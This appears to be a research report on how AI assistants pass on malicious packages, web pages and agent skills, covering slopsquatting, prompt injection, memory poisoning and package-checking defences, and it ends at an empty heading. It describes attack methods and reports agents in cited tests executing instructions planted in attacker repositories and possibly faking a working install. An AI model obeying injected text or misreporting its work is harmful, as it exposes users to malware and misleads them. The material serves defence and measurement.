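# How AI assistants pass on malicious links, packages and tools, and how they can check their sources

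## How attacker content reaches a user through an honest assistant

An AI assistant is a language model built into a product to answer users, and many assistants can also search the web, open pages or run commands. An agent is an assistant that acts by itself over several steps, for example to install software. Either can expose its user to an attack, even when the user asked an ordinary question and the company behind the product meant well. This happens when an outsider controls something the answer points to, such as a bundle of code, a web page or an add-on. The assistant relays the attacker's content, which means that it passes the content on or acts on it without any harmful purpose.

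### Where an answer comes from

An assistant draws on what its model learned in training and on what it fetches while answering. Training gives the model a lot of knowledge, but no list of real names to check against. The model writes by predicting the next piece of text from the text so far, so it can produce a plausible name that doesn't exist as fluently as a real one. Researchers call such an output a hallucination.

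Developers add retrieval, which fetches pages, files or search results during the answer, partly to fix this weakness. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) lists fewer hallucinations and answers that reach beyond the training data among its benefits. In a typical web assistant, the software sends a search query, opens some of the results, puts their text into the prompt beside the user's question, and has the model write one answer from all of it. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback of that last step. Readers of a review site weigh the reviews themselves, but a blended answer can hide which claim came from where, so a sentence from a business with a stake in the answer may read like the assistant's own judgement.

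### Who may claim an unused name

Assistants recommend many things by name, and anyone can register most names that are not already in use. A package is a bundle of reusable code that a developer installs by name with one command, and a registry is the public service that supplies it, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) notes that anyone with an email address can publish on these two registries and that neither reviews a first upload.

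Whoever registers a package name first usually keeps it. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, if a developer runs a project elsewhere and a stranger has taken its name on PyPI, PyPI will not transfer the name, even if the outside project has become well known and the stranger's has not. PyPI does remove malware and empty placeholder packages, and it blocks certain names in advance for security reasons. npm also forbids squatting, but according to its *Dispute Resolution* page, staff do not actively look for it, and a name in use is not necessarily one that npm considers valid.

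Names elsewhere on the internet are also easy to claim. The address of a repository, which holds a project's code and files on a host such as GitHub, combines the owner's account name with a project name, and GitHub gives out account names first come, first served. Domains, the registrable part of a web address, work the same way. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, says people and organisations anywhere can register one for a fee through an accredited registrar. According to CENTR's *How do disputes about domain names get resolved?*, registries generally do not assess whether the applicant has any right to the name. The security company Snyk found that a text file and a week-old GitHub account were enough to publish on ClawHub, a newer marketplace for skills, the add-ons of instructions and scripts that an agent installs to learn a task.

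Small developers could hardly publish without open registration. But because anyone can register a name, an assistant that finds a working link or package can conclude only that somebody registered its name.

### Three routes

Suppose a hobbyist asks an assistant for Python code that reads data from a home electricity meter. The assistant writes the code and includes a command to install a package whose name combines the meter's brand with a word for the task. Nobody had published a package by that name when the model was trained. But an attacker has asked several models similar questions, noticed the same name recurring in their answers, and registered it. When the hobbyist runs the command, it downloads the attacker's code from the registry, and that code copies the passwords saved in the hobbyist's browser.

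An attacker can cheaply find package names that assistants invent. Churilov estimates the cost of a sweep of nearly 200,000 model answers at about $1,160. In that sweep, five recent models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. Registering an invented name is free. Until someone registers it, the install command fails and the hobbyist loses a minute, but once an attacker does, the package exists and passes a simple existence check.

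An attacker who plants a web page can reach users through an assistant that makes nothing up. For example, a user might want a free program that turns scanned letters into editable text. An attacker has published a comparison of such programs that ranks their own first, or has added the same claim to a page that accepts public contributions. The assistant searches, opens the page, and recommends the program with its download link. The page is real, the link works, and the summary is accurate, but the program locks the user's files for ransom.

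An attacker can also own the tool an assistant uses. For example, a freelancer might ask an agent to put a year of receipts into a spreadsheet, and the agent installs a skill for the job from a public marketplace. The skill works, but some weeks later its author publishes a new version with instructions to send a copy of every bank statement to an outside server. Snyk points out that skills inherit the agent's full permissions, so the agent can do this without further approval. The operator of a tool server, an outside program that an assistant calls for data or actions, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), has a similar opportunity. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes real malware that carried a list of more than 100 file locations where developers keep keys, tokens and passwords. The platforms removed the reported skills within 12 hours,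 though copies may survive elsewhere.

These routes can combine, as when a name that one model made up ends up in documents that other models retrieve. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, registered an npm package name that a model had hallucinated. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions to install it, because developers had copied, adapted and translated skill files without checking them. The package was empty but still drew downloads, some of them from agents. Companies' own documentation can also mention unclaimed names. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* covers researchers who found such references on 120 domains. An attacker can register a name that an honest page already mentions, without having to write or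 alter a page.

### Slopsquatting and two older tricks

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that models tend to hallucinate, so that people or agents install the registrant's code. Seth Larson, developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, coined the word in April 2025, and Andrew Nesbitt, creator of the open-source data service Ecosyste.ms, spread it with a post. Gooding (2025) credited both of them on 8 April.

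Churilov compares it to two older tricks. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two keystrokes away from that of a popular package and waits for somebody to mistype. In dependency confusion, which the researcher Alex Birsan disclosed in 2021, the attacker publishes a package on the public registry under the same name as a company's private internal package, and the company's installation software may fetch the public one instead.

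Typosquatting, dependency confusion and package hallucination need different defences because the mistake happens in a different place in each. In typosquatting, the developer mistypes the name. A tool that compares spellings with those of popular packages will catch many of these errors, but it is little help when a model hallucinates a name that doesn't resemble a popular one. In dependency confusion, the developer has the right name but the installation software gets the package from the wrong place, so the fix is largely to change how the company configures its software.

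### False content and prompt injection

The attacker who planted that comparison page can lie, writing that the program is safe and that professional archivists prefer it. If this works, the model repeats the false claims as true. The attacker can also add a line, perhaps invisible to human readers, that orders any AI model to recommend the program and leave out its rivals. If the model follows that order, it is treating a stranger's text as though the user had written it. This second method is prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes as instructions in external content that try to make a model do something the user did not ask for.

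Injected instructions work because a language model does not separate data from commands. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where engineers can keep the two strictly apart. A language model predicts the next piece of text from everything in the prompt, so a hidden sentence in a job applicant's CV can compete with the recruiter's own instructions.

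Developers have built defences against instructions in outside text. They mark the text as data, train models to give the user's instructions priority, or scan retrieved pages for anything that looks like a command. These defences do not catch a false claim that contains no instruction. Schlichtkrull, who calls this method an "attack by content", compares two airline-ticket sellers who quote the same price. One tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The refund offer contains no instruction, and the agent cannot tell from the page whether it is a bargain or a fraud.

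*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested its author's own screening system on an agent's long-term memory, the store of notes that the agent consults in later sessions. The system caught 83% of injected instructions in one test, but it refused none of 360 plain false statements, such as a wrong count of a user's playlists. Those statements made up 1.2% of the store, yet the agent's accuracy on a standard set of memory questions fell from 85% to 30%. This is one system and one kind of storage, but the reason seems general, because a filter can't spot a wrong number unless it already has the right one. OpenAI similarly says that products that screen incoming text have to detect lies, often without the necessary context.

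Models often accept deceptive sources. Schlichtkrull showed 19 models 60 deceptive documents on subjects such as charity, finance and health, and asked whether each belonged in a summary for the user. The most careful model, Claude Sonnet 4, accepted 62%, and the average was 89%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Caville and colleagues tested two more recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. An automated attacker had up to 20 rounds to edit one of the pages supplied to the model so that it would recommend a chosen business first. The attacker succeeded in 62 of 124 trials. Plain claims about the business's rank, and lists that already put it first, generally worked better than instructions to the model, though how much better depended on the model. The experiment supplied the edited page directly, so it doesn't show how often such a page would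 appear in a live search.

Outside information did help all 19 models Schlichtkrull tested. A sentence refuting the document reduced the share of documents that got through, and a warning about the document's source reduced it more. For GPT-4.1, the share fell from 90% to 45% with the refutation, 25% with the warning, and 7% with both. This is encouraging for anyone who wants assistants to verify sources, but it is close to a best case. Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and warnings ready-made, and notes that the best automated fact-checkers get only 60–65% of real-world claims right. Every document in the test was also an attack, so the results do not show how many good documents the same treatment would reject.

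Karunanidhi's work suggests that this last number could be large. The memory system ranked notes by adding a score for similarity to the question to a score for how trustworthy their channel was. At the original setting, an untrusted note could outrank a trusted one if its similarity score was 0.175 higher. The false notes had gained 0.32 by echoing the question's wording, so the defence had no measurable effect. Accuracy recovered when Karunanidhi raised the weight on trust until the false notes ranked below the trusted ones. But a blanket preference for trusted sources is a poor substitute for checking each item. When the correct answers themselves arrived through an untrusted channel, as much of the web would, the system retrieved none of them for any of 120 questions, and accuracy dropped to 4%.

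In practice, attackers combine false claims with instructions. OpenAI reproduces an email in which the attacker discusses a company restructuring, falsely claims that the reader's assistant already has full authorisation, and then asks for an employee's details. The false claim is meant to make the request look legitimate. In testing, the attack worked half the time.

### When the assistant acts instead of advising

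When an assistant only gives advice, a person has to act on it before it can do harm, and may spot the problem first. A hobbyist might look up a package before installing it, and somebody about to pay a bill might notice that the address is wrong. This safeguard is easy to overrate. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls following a product's documentation to a package that did not exist. If an attacker had registered it, a prompt would have asked for permission to install, with nothing to distinguish malware from a legitimate tool. "I would've just hit y," Eriksen writes, adding that everyone does.

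An agent can remove even this weak check. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user asks a coding agent to copy a repository and gives only the project's name, as people do because few remember who owns it. The model fills in the owner from memory. If it guesses wrong and an attacker has registered that name, the agent downloads the attacker's repository, reads the instructions planted inside, and may carry them out using its access to the command line. A hallucinated owner name can therefore lead to a prompt injection even when the user typed the project's name correctly.

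The researchers tested this attack on working products, with 20 attempts for each test of a coding tool. The coding agent Windsurf fetched their repository all 20 times and executed the planted instructions 13 times. Across the coding tools, the full attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of attempts. A similar test with skills on general-purpose agents succeeded in 40% to 100% of attempts. The researchers had picked names that models tend to get wrong, so these figures measure the success of well-targeted attacks and are little evidence of how often everyday requests go wrong. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) describes a similar, harmless trial. An agent recommended a skill that did not exist, and the researchers then published a placeholder under that name. When told to install the skill, the agent searched GitHub, found the placeholder and installed it.

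An assistant that can act can also do more damage. David C advises builders to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to all the agent's tools, and to limit those tools accordingly. OpenAI tries to keep dangerous actions from happening without the user's knowledge, for instance by showing the user what information is about to be sent and asking for confirmation. These measures limit the damage after a deception has succeeded. They help much less when an assistant only gives advice, because the user then takes the dangerous action, and no software restriction applies to a person who reads out a card number or installs a program at home.

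### An order of work

Anyone who builds or evaluates such an assistant can start by measuring how often the model names things that do not exist or are not what the user meant. The next step is source verification, which means checking that an item exists, is the right one, and comes from the party named as its source. The check differs for packages, repositories, skills, web addresses and search results. Some checks will be incomplete, so the builder has to decide what the assistant should do and say when that happens. The whole assistant then needs testing on cases where an attacker controls the easy answer. Some attacks will still succeed, so someone has to decide beforehand who is responsible when they do.

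## Measuring how often models name packages that do not exist

Nonexistent package names are easier to count than most assistant errors, because anyone can look a name up in the registry. Two large studies have counted them. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models in *We Have a Package for You!*, which was published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and rechecked every name that November. The recheck lowered each model's rate by about a fifth, so interpreting these rates requires knowing how they were measured.

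### From a prompt to a rate

The tester starts with coding questions that resemble what users ask. Spracklen's team took half of theirs from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and had a language model write the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The mix affects the measured rate. In Churilov's data, models invented about 5% of the packages they mentioned when answering the model-written prompts, and 2–3% when answering the Stack Overflow questions. Models invent packages much more often when prompts are deliberately misleading. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave 300 prompts to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and let it retry once whenever their detector flagged a package. After the retry, the detector flagged nothing on routine data-engineering tasks, but it still flagged something 73% of the time in the group of prompts with the worst results.

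The tester then records the answer to each prompt, along with the exact model version, the settings and the time. A program extracts the package names from the answers. This is easy for install commands, because the installer fetches whatever name follows `pip install` or `npm install`. It is harder for import statements, which load modules into code, because a module often has a different name from the package that supplies it. For example, image-processing code may import the module `cv2`, which comes in the package `opencv-python`.

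Churilov looked up each name on the live registry in two independent ways, then repeated both lookups at least 12 hours later. He counted a name as absent only if all four lookups agreed, and put errors and disagreements in a separate "unknown" category.

The models answered in April, but the lookup was in November, by which time someone could have registered a name that a model had invented. So Churilov also compared each existing package's creation date with the time of the answer. If the package was created after the answer, the model had invented the name. Without this check, a model's score would improve each time an attacker registered one of its invented names.

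The last step is to count the invented packages, either as a share of all package mentions or as a share of all answers. With some changes, the procedure also works for other languages. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) extends it to Rust. *Secure or Suspect* (2025) covers Go, where an install command contains a web address, and treats a package as invented if that address is unreachable. This check seems weaker than a registry lookup, because a temporary outage would presumably make a real package look invented.

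### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues used language models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Of the 2.23 million package recommendations in these samples, 19.7% named packages that did not exist, including 205,474 distinct names. This rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26% and 36%.

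The researchers got most of these names by asking each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages would help with the original question. They did this because only about 7% of the output contained install commands, and they judged import statements too unreliable to use. A programmer whose code fails because of a missing package might well ask the same thing. But the second prompt required the reply to begin with a package name, so the model could not answer that none was needed. That may have raised the rates somewhat.

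An invented name is more useful to an attacker if the model keeps producing it. To test how often names recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. In the main experiment, the prompts that asked for package lists ran at a temperature of 0.01, which leaves almost no randomness in the output. If the reruns kept that setting, an assistant with more usual settings would probably repeat invented names less often than these figures suggest.

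The study also found that few of the invented Python names were misspellings. Only 13% were within two characters of a real package's name, and almost half were at least six characters away. Only 0.17% were names of packages that had once existed. Confusion between languages played a larger part, as 8.7% were names of real JavaScript packages. All 16 models also did worse on questions and packages that had become popular in the past year, which fits the idea that models invent more names when they have little relevant training data.

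### Five models in 2026

Churilov collected 199,840 answers from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The table shows the corrected rates. A refusal here means the model declined or returned no usable code.

| Model | Invented, % of Python mentions | Invented, % of JavaScript mentions | Invented, % of all mentions | Answers with an invented name, % | Refusals, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
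| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

Overall, these five models did about as well as the commercial models of 2024. All five named nonexistent packages less often than GPT-4 Turbo in JavaScript, where its rate was 4.00%, but more often in Python, where its rate was 3.59%. Every model tested now does worse in Python than in JavaScript, a reversal from 2024. Churilov suggests that Python's naming habits are less uniform than npm's, which gives a model more ways to build a plausible wrong name.

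This may not mean that the rate fell for Python, because the two studies extracted names differently. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked models for package names, while Churilov took names from install commands and imports. Churilov probably still counted some correct Python imports as invented packages.

The gap between open and commercial models has closed in this group, where the only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, falls among the commercial ones. Much of the change probably comes from the researchers' choice of models. The open models of 2024 were mostly small, with 1 to 34 billion parameters, and the researchers ran them in compressed form, while DeepSeek V3.2 competes with the leading commercial models. Churilov also suggests that developers now use more similar methods after the initial training, and that they may have little left to gain from cleaning up package references in the training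 data. Nobody has tested either explanation. The DeepSeek model that answered may not have been V3.2, because the company's service returned a different version name during the same period.

Small open models still often name packages that do not exist. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and report a hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python packages, even after correcting for a common counting error. An assistant built on a small model that runs on the user's own computer is likely to have a rate closer to the 2024 figures for open models than to those in the table above.

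### Mentions or answers

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer. It refused 31.5% of the prompts. Refusals name no packages, so they lower the rate per answer without affecting the rate per mention.

Dividing by the number of prompts each model answered gives a third ranking. About 3.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's answers contain an invented name, compared with 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.7% for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4-mini's lead over Haiku in the per-answer column was not statistically significant. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning effort to save money, so a different setting might change both its refusals and its errors.

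For a builder, the share of answers that name a nonexistent package is closer to what a user experiences, as long as the refusal rate is reported next to it. Without that rate, a model can look safe just because it often refuses to answer. The share of package mentions that are nonexistent is better for comparing how reliable models are when they do name packages.

### Errors that inflate the rate

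Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. Those figures still circulate, for example in an October 2026 conference programme from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026). The corrected paper lists the errors in them for each model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction lowered the number of mentions of nonexistent packages from 1,394 to 1,098.

Import names caused most of that drop. In 189 of the mentions, Haiku wrote a correct import statement, but the old method looked up the module's name as if it were a package name. The new version uses a public table that maps about 1,157 import names to their packages. It doesn't apply the table to names that also appeared in an install command. This exception is sensible because `import cv2` is correct code, but `pip install cv2` fetches whatever someone has published under that exact name.

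Another 51 mentions were of packages that already existed when Haiku named them. The old method missed them because it compared names with package lists from 2025, and developers published these packages later. A further 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, such as ones containing spaces, so no attacker could register them. The remaining 12 were either spelling variants of real packages or names whose status Churilov could not determine.

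The same corrections shortened the list of names that all five models invent. Earlier versions reported 127 names, but the stored data contained 139. The corrected list has 104, because 26 of the 139 came only from correct import statements and others belonged to packages that already existed.

Djire and colleagues ran into a similar problem because modules such as `os` and `json` come with Python and appear in no registry, so a plain lookup counts them as nonexistent. When the team added a list of built-in modules, the measured rate for Python fell from 32.3% to the 24.7% given above. Churilov found no built-in modules among the names in question, so the size of this error seems to depend on how the names were collected.

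Raj and Sahu's first extractor searched whole answers, including the English around the code, and mistook words such as "github" and "python" for package names. It also mistook abbreviations inside the code for packages. That version flagged a package in 79% of runs. The share fell to 57% after they limited the search to code and parsed it properly, and to 30% after they added a table of import names and updated the detector's software. The sets of prompts overlapped but were not identical, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of each fix. Still, most of the original flags were for names that the model had not invented.

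Some errors make the rate too low. Churilov's extractor reads only the first package in a `pip install` command and ignores other installation tools. More importantly, a name counts as real if a package with that name existed at the time, even if an attacker had uploaded it. In Raj and Sahu's runs, half of the 179 flags were for names already on PyPI, which their detector flagged because of missing maintainers or source links. That is a weak basis for calling a package malicious, and 36 of those flags were for a single name, `pil`, which resembles the import name of Pillow. But their result shows that a model can name an existing package that isn't the one the user needs, and a count of missing names can't detect that error.

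### Names that several models invent

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model each, which suggested that an attacker would have to study every model separately. The 104 shared names in Churilov's study weaken that conclusion. They make up only 4.6% of its 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of the mentions of such names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of the shared names could reach users of all four companies behind the five models.

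On average, two models shared 22% of their combined invented package names. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared the most, with 344 of 1,005. The overlap could come from shared training data or from similar naming habits, but the data don't show which.

The shared names probably have ordinary origins. If many tutorials call a package by its module name or a nickname, every model trained on those tutorials learns the same mistake. Models also extend naming patterns too far. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules whose names look like separate npm packages. Ember supplies them only inside its main package, but all five models treated some of them as installable separately. Better training at one company would not remove such a name from other companies' models.

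An attacker cannot register all 104 names. Four are in parts of npm's namespace that belong to an organisation, so outsiders cannot publish there. PyPI's security team reviewed the longer, earlier list and said that PyPI's rules left 41 of the names open to registration, but did not say which. There is no updated PyPI figure for the corrected list. The security company Socket judged 12 of the npm names registrable, and all 12 are still on the corrected list.

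### How often somebody registers an invented name

An accident helped Churilov measure how often people register invented names. On 30 April 2026, a day after privately disclosing the list of shared names to PyPI and Socket, Churilov published it by mistake, and it stayed public until November. If publication attracts attackers, people should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

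Publishing a list of package names that all five models had invented did not lead anyone to register them, as far as the data can show. The main test compared these names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched for length and frequency. Nobody had registered any of the 87 published names in that comparison, but 2 of the 101 unpublished names had been registered. This is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe. By the paper's calculation, the test could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise in the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%. The open archive that held the list had also been downloaded just 20 times, so few attackers may have seen it.

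Overall, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. Registrations of unpublished names typically came about three months into the period. One of the 25 packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the files of the other 22, whose publishers could be attackers, researchers, or developers who liked the name.

At least 23 of the names that models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries later removed. npm now holds 13 of these names with its own placeholder packages, so an install command for them should fetch nothing dangerous. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone. The attackers may have chosen these names for reasons unrelated to AI, but a model that keeps suggesting them would send users to anyone who managed to register them again.

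The 1% figure also matters for defences that check names against the registry, because once someone registers an invented name, it passes the check. The training method in *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) is one of these defences, since it uses a registry lookup to label names as real or invented.

### From a rate to an exposure

Suppose that an assistant mentions one million packages and invents 4% of them, or 40,000, a rate within the range in the table. If every invented name is equally common, and people register the same share of names as in Churilov's study, then about 440 of the invented mentions (25 in 2,282) point to a name that somebody later registers, and about 18 (1 in 2,282) point to confirmed malware.

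Some names come up more often than others, however. By the study's counts, an average name on the shared list would receive about 163 of the 40,000 mentions, and an average name outside it about 11. The one confirmed malware package was outside the list, so 11 is a better estimate than 18 for its share. If an attacker registered one average name from the list, about 163 more mentions would point to malware. The total therefore depends heavily on which names attackers choose, and a sensible attacker would choose common ones.

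The malware figure is a lower bound for other reasons too. It counts the 22 uninspected packages as harmless and covers only about six months. It also leaves out names that already belonged to a malicious package when the model suggested them, because the procedure counts those packages as existing.

Not every mention leads to an installation. Some users never run the code, and others run it before an attacker has registered the name. The 440 and the 18 are best read as the number of chances an attacker would have after registering the names. Nobody seems to know what fraction of such chances ends in an infected computer.

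### Newer models and agents

Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for models released after March 2026. Spracklen and colleagues released their prompts in January 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low. A builder who wants a current rate should write new prompts, preferably based on questions the product's users ask, and repeat the whole procedure.

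The biggest gap is that Churilov tested models without search or any other way to check a name, while many coding products can now check a registry or try the install command themselves. *Slopsquatting*, from the security vendor TrendAI, says that live checks in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex reduce invented dependencies but don't eliminate them. That is plausible, but it isn't a rate that can be compared with the 3.63–5.02%.

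Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* reports that 27.76% of 36,870 upgrade recommendations from GPT-5, a newer model, named a version that did not exist. This is much higher than the rates for invented package names, but it counts invented versions of packages. A stranger cannot normally publish a new version of somebody else's package, so such an error will break a build but is much less useful to an attacker than an unclaimed name.

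Coding agents that work on established projects may name new packages much less often than a chatbot that answers questions from scratch. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of code changes that five coding agents had proposed to public projects. Only 1.3% added a new dependency, meaning a package the project had not listed before. The share was 2.8% in Python and 0.1% in TypeScript and JavaScript. But the study did not check whether the packages existed, and it covered only the changes that agents submitted. An agent could have installed a wrong package while working and removed it before submitting its changes.

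Agents could also fail in a way that a count of nonexistent package names misses. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tests whether agents setting up a project report that they cannot obtain a package it needs or invent the missing components. An invented component would not directly expose anyone to an attacker, since the agent would have written it itself. But a tester shouldn't take an agent's report of a working installation as proof that it found the real package, because it could have invented a replacement.

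Package registries have data that could help answer this. When somebody tries to install a package that does not exist, the registry returns an error and can log the name. In *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (2025), Andrew Nesbitt recalls discussing with Seth Larson how these logs could reveal which missing names people try to install, and so which ones an attacker would most like to own. Such logs would count attempted installations instead of mentions, including attempts by agents. Attackers could also use them to choose which names to register, so a registry would have good reason to keep the names private and publish only the totals.

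## Checking a package before recommending or installing it

Every model Churilov tested named some packages that don't exist, so an assistant needs to check each package before passing on its name. The first check in the list below is whether the package exists, because an unregistered name has no age, publisher or files to examine.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the name exist on the registry? | Invented names that nobody has registered | Invented names that an attacker has registered |
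| 2. Is it the package the user needs? | Real packages for another purpose or another language | Fakes whose description copies the real project |
| 3. How old are the package and this release? | Fresh fakes, and hijacked releases that registries soon remove | Fakes that an attacker has left to age |
| 4. Who publishes it? | Strangers using a known project's name | Attackers using the real publisher's account |
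| 5. Does it have a malware record? | Packages that somebody has reported | Malware that nobody has noticed yet |
| 6. Does its provenance match the project's source code? | Impostors who cannot build from the real repository | Attacks from inside the real project's build system |
| 7. Does it run scripts on installation? | Code that would run before anyone uses the package | Code that runs when a program loads the package |

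### When an attacker has registered the name

Checking that a package exists takes one request to the registry. If the package is missing, the assistant should leave the name out of its answer, because a user may save the install command in a script and run it months later, when someone may have registered the name.

The existence of a package is little evidence that it is safe, because an attacker may have registered a name that an assistant invented. Checking for existence catches only the invented names that nobody has registered, so it misses the ones attackers thought worth using. TrendAI warns that PyPI lookups give a "false sense of security" for this reason.

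A builder can recover some of the lost information by logging the package names a model produces and the dates it produces them. If the model produced a name in spring, when no such package existed, a package that appears under that name in autumn is suspicious. Churilov compared dates in the same way.

Attackers can also corrupt training by registering invented names. The method in *LLM Ghostbusters* trains a model to stop producing names that a registry lookup labels as invented. If an attacker registers a name before the lookup, the lookup labels it valid, so the training doesn't discourage the model from producing it and may even reinforce it. Churilov, who credits that paper with pointing out the problem, calls it oracle poisoning; the "oracle" is the registry, whose labels the training treats as correct. This seems worse than fooling a single check, because the error affects everyone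 who uses the trained model until somebody retrains it.

Checking names against a package list from before the attack would avoid this, but it would also label genuine newer packages as invented. A training team could instead keep the live lookup and set doubtful names aside rather than label them valid. These would include packages that appeared after the model first produced the name, packages with malware records, and the empty placeholders npm leaves when it removes malware. Churilov already measures these groups separately.

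### Limiting the model to listed names

A builder can also prevent a model from writing a nonexistent package name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing the scores a model uses to choose its next token, which is a word or piece of a word. When the model starts a `pip install` command in a block of code, PackMonitor begins comparing the unfinished package name with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. If a token could not lead to any listed name, PackMonitor sets its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. The model can end the name only when it has written a complete entry from the list.

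Building the search structure for such a list takes about four seconds, so PackMonitor builds it once and reloads it in under a tenth of a second. On each of five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, PackMonitor cut the share of invented packages to zero, from between 3.3% and 8.4%, and added between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds to an average answer.

The tested alternatives to PackMonitor all left some invented names. Adding real package names to the prompt lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented names from 8.4% to 5.8%, and asking the model to check its own answer lowered it to 7.6%. On a different set of prompts, further training on clean examples lowered the rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but it also cut the model's score on HumanEval, a standard coding test, from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left all five HumanEval scores unchanged, though this is less impressive than it sounds because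 the test asks for short functions that rarely need an install command.

The zero follows from the design, because PackMonitor lets the model write only names on its list, and every name on the list counts as valid. Users may still get the wrong package. When a model starts to write a name that does not exist, PackMonitor forces it to finish with a listed name that starts the same way, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this was the package the user needed. A list copied from the registry also includes any packages that attackers have published. The software allows a company to use a shorter list of packages it has approved instead.

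The tested version covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not dependency files or the work of coding agents. It also needs access to the scores inside the model, which providers of closed models do not usually give their customers.

### Detecting, retrying and searching

Raj and Sahu check package names after the model has written its answer. Their pipeline, from August 2026, looks up each package on PyPI and passes those that exist to a classifier, a small program trained to spot suspicious packages from their names and registry information. If either step flags a package, the pipeline runs the model again with a setting that makes its output more varied. If that also fails, the pipeline switches to a larger model.

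Of 300 prompts, 186 produced an unflagged answer on the first try. The retry produced unflagged answers for 28 of the remaining 114, and the larger model did so for 14 of the 85 it received. In total, 228 prompts (76%) ended without a flag, and the other 72 would have ended in a warning not to install. More than a third of the prompts were deliberately misleading, so results should be better for everyday requests. The larger model probably helped so little because both models were from Meta's Llama family and tended to generate the same nonexistent package names. The researchers suggest using a second model from another family, but they did not test one.

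The classifier combined 400 decision trees, but a one-line rule that flags any package listing neither a maintainer nor a GitHub link did just as well. The comparison used only 2 to 12 invented names for each of seven models. An attacker can get past the rule by adding a GitHub link, which takes a minute. The rule may also flag legitimate packages that have no GitHub link, because PyPI's public interface does not show maintainers for most projects. Passing this pipeline is therefore only weak evidence that the packages in an answer are safe.

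The pipeline first looks for a package on PyPI under the original name, and uses its table to translate import names into package names only if there isn't one. This order is worth copying because if the pipeline translated first, an attacker could register an import name as a package, and the pipeline would check the genuine package while the user installed the attacker's.

Coding agents can search for information while they work, which should help them avoid inventing package names. TrendAI's 2025 tests, published under the Trend Micro name, began with 100 web-development tasks that asked for very recent Python libraries. Eleven models without tools usually named only real packages, but some answers contained two to four invented ones. The researcher then ran the ten tasks that had produced the most invented names by hand on three coding tools. Claude Code and Codex roughly halved the number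 of invented names. Cursor, with added tool servers for documentation, web search and step-by-step planning, invented the fewest but still invented some.

Ten tasks are too few to give a precise rate, and some of them told the tool to use libraries that did not exist. The report describes Cursor's set-up as validation against a live index, but none of the three added servers looked up packages in a registry. That may explain one of Cursor's errors, listing a JavaScript tool as a Python package. A PyPI lookup would have caught this if the name wasn't registered there. The tests suggest that searching reduces invented names, but they don't show how much a compulsory registry check would help.

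### Finding the right package and its publisher

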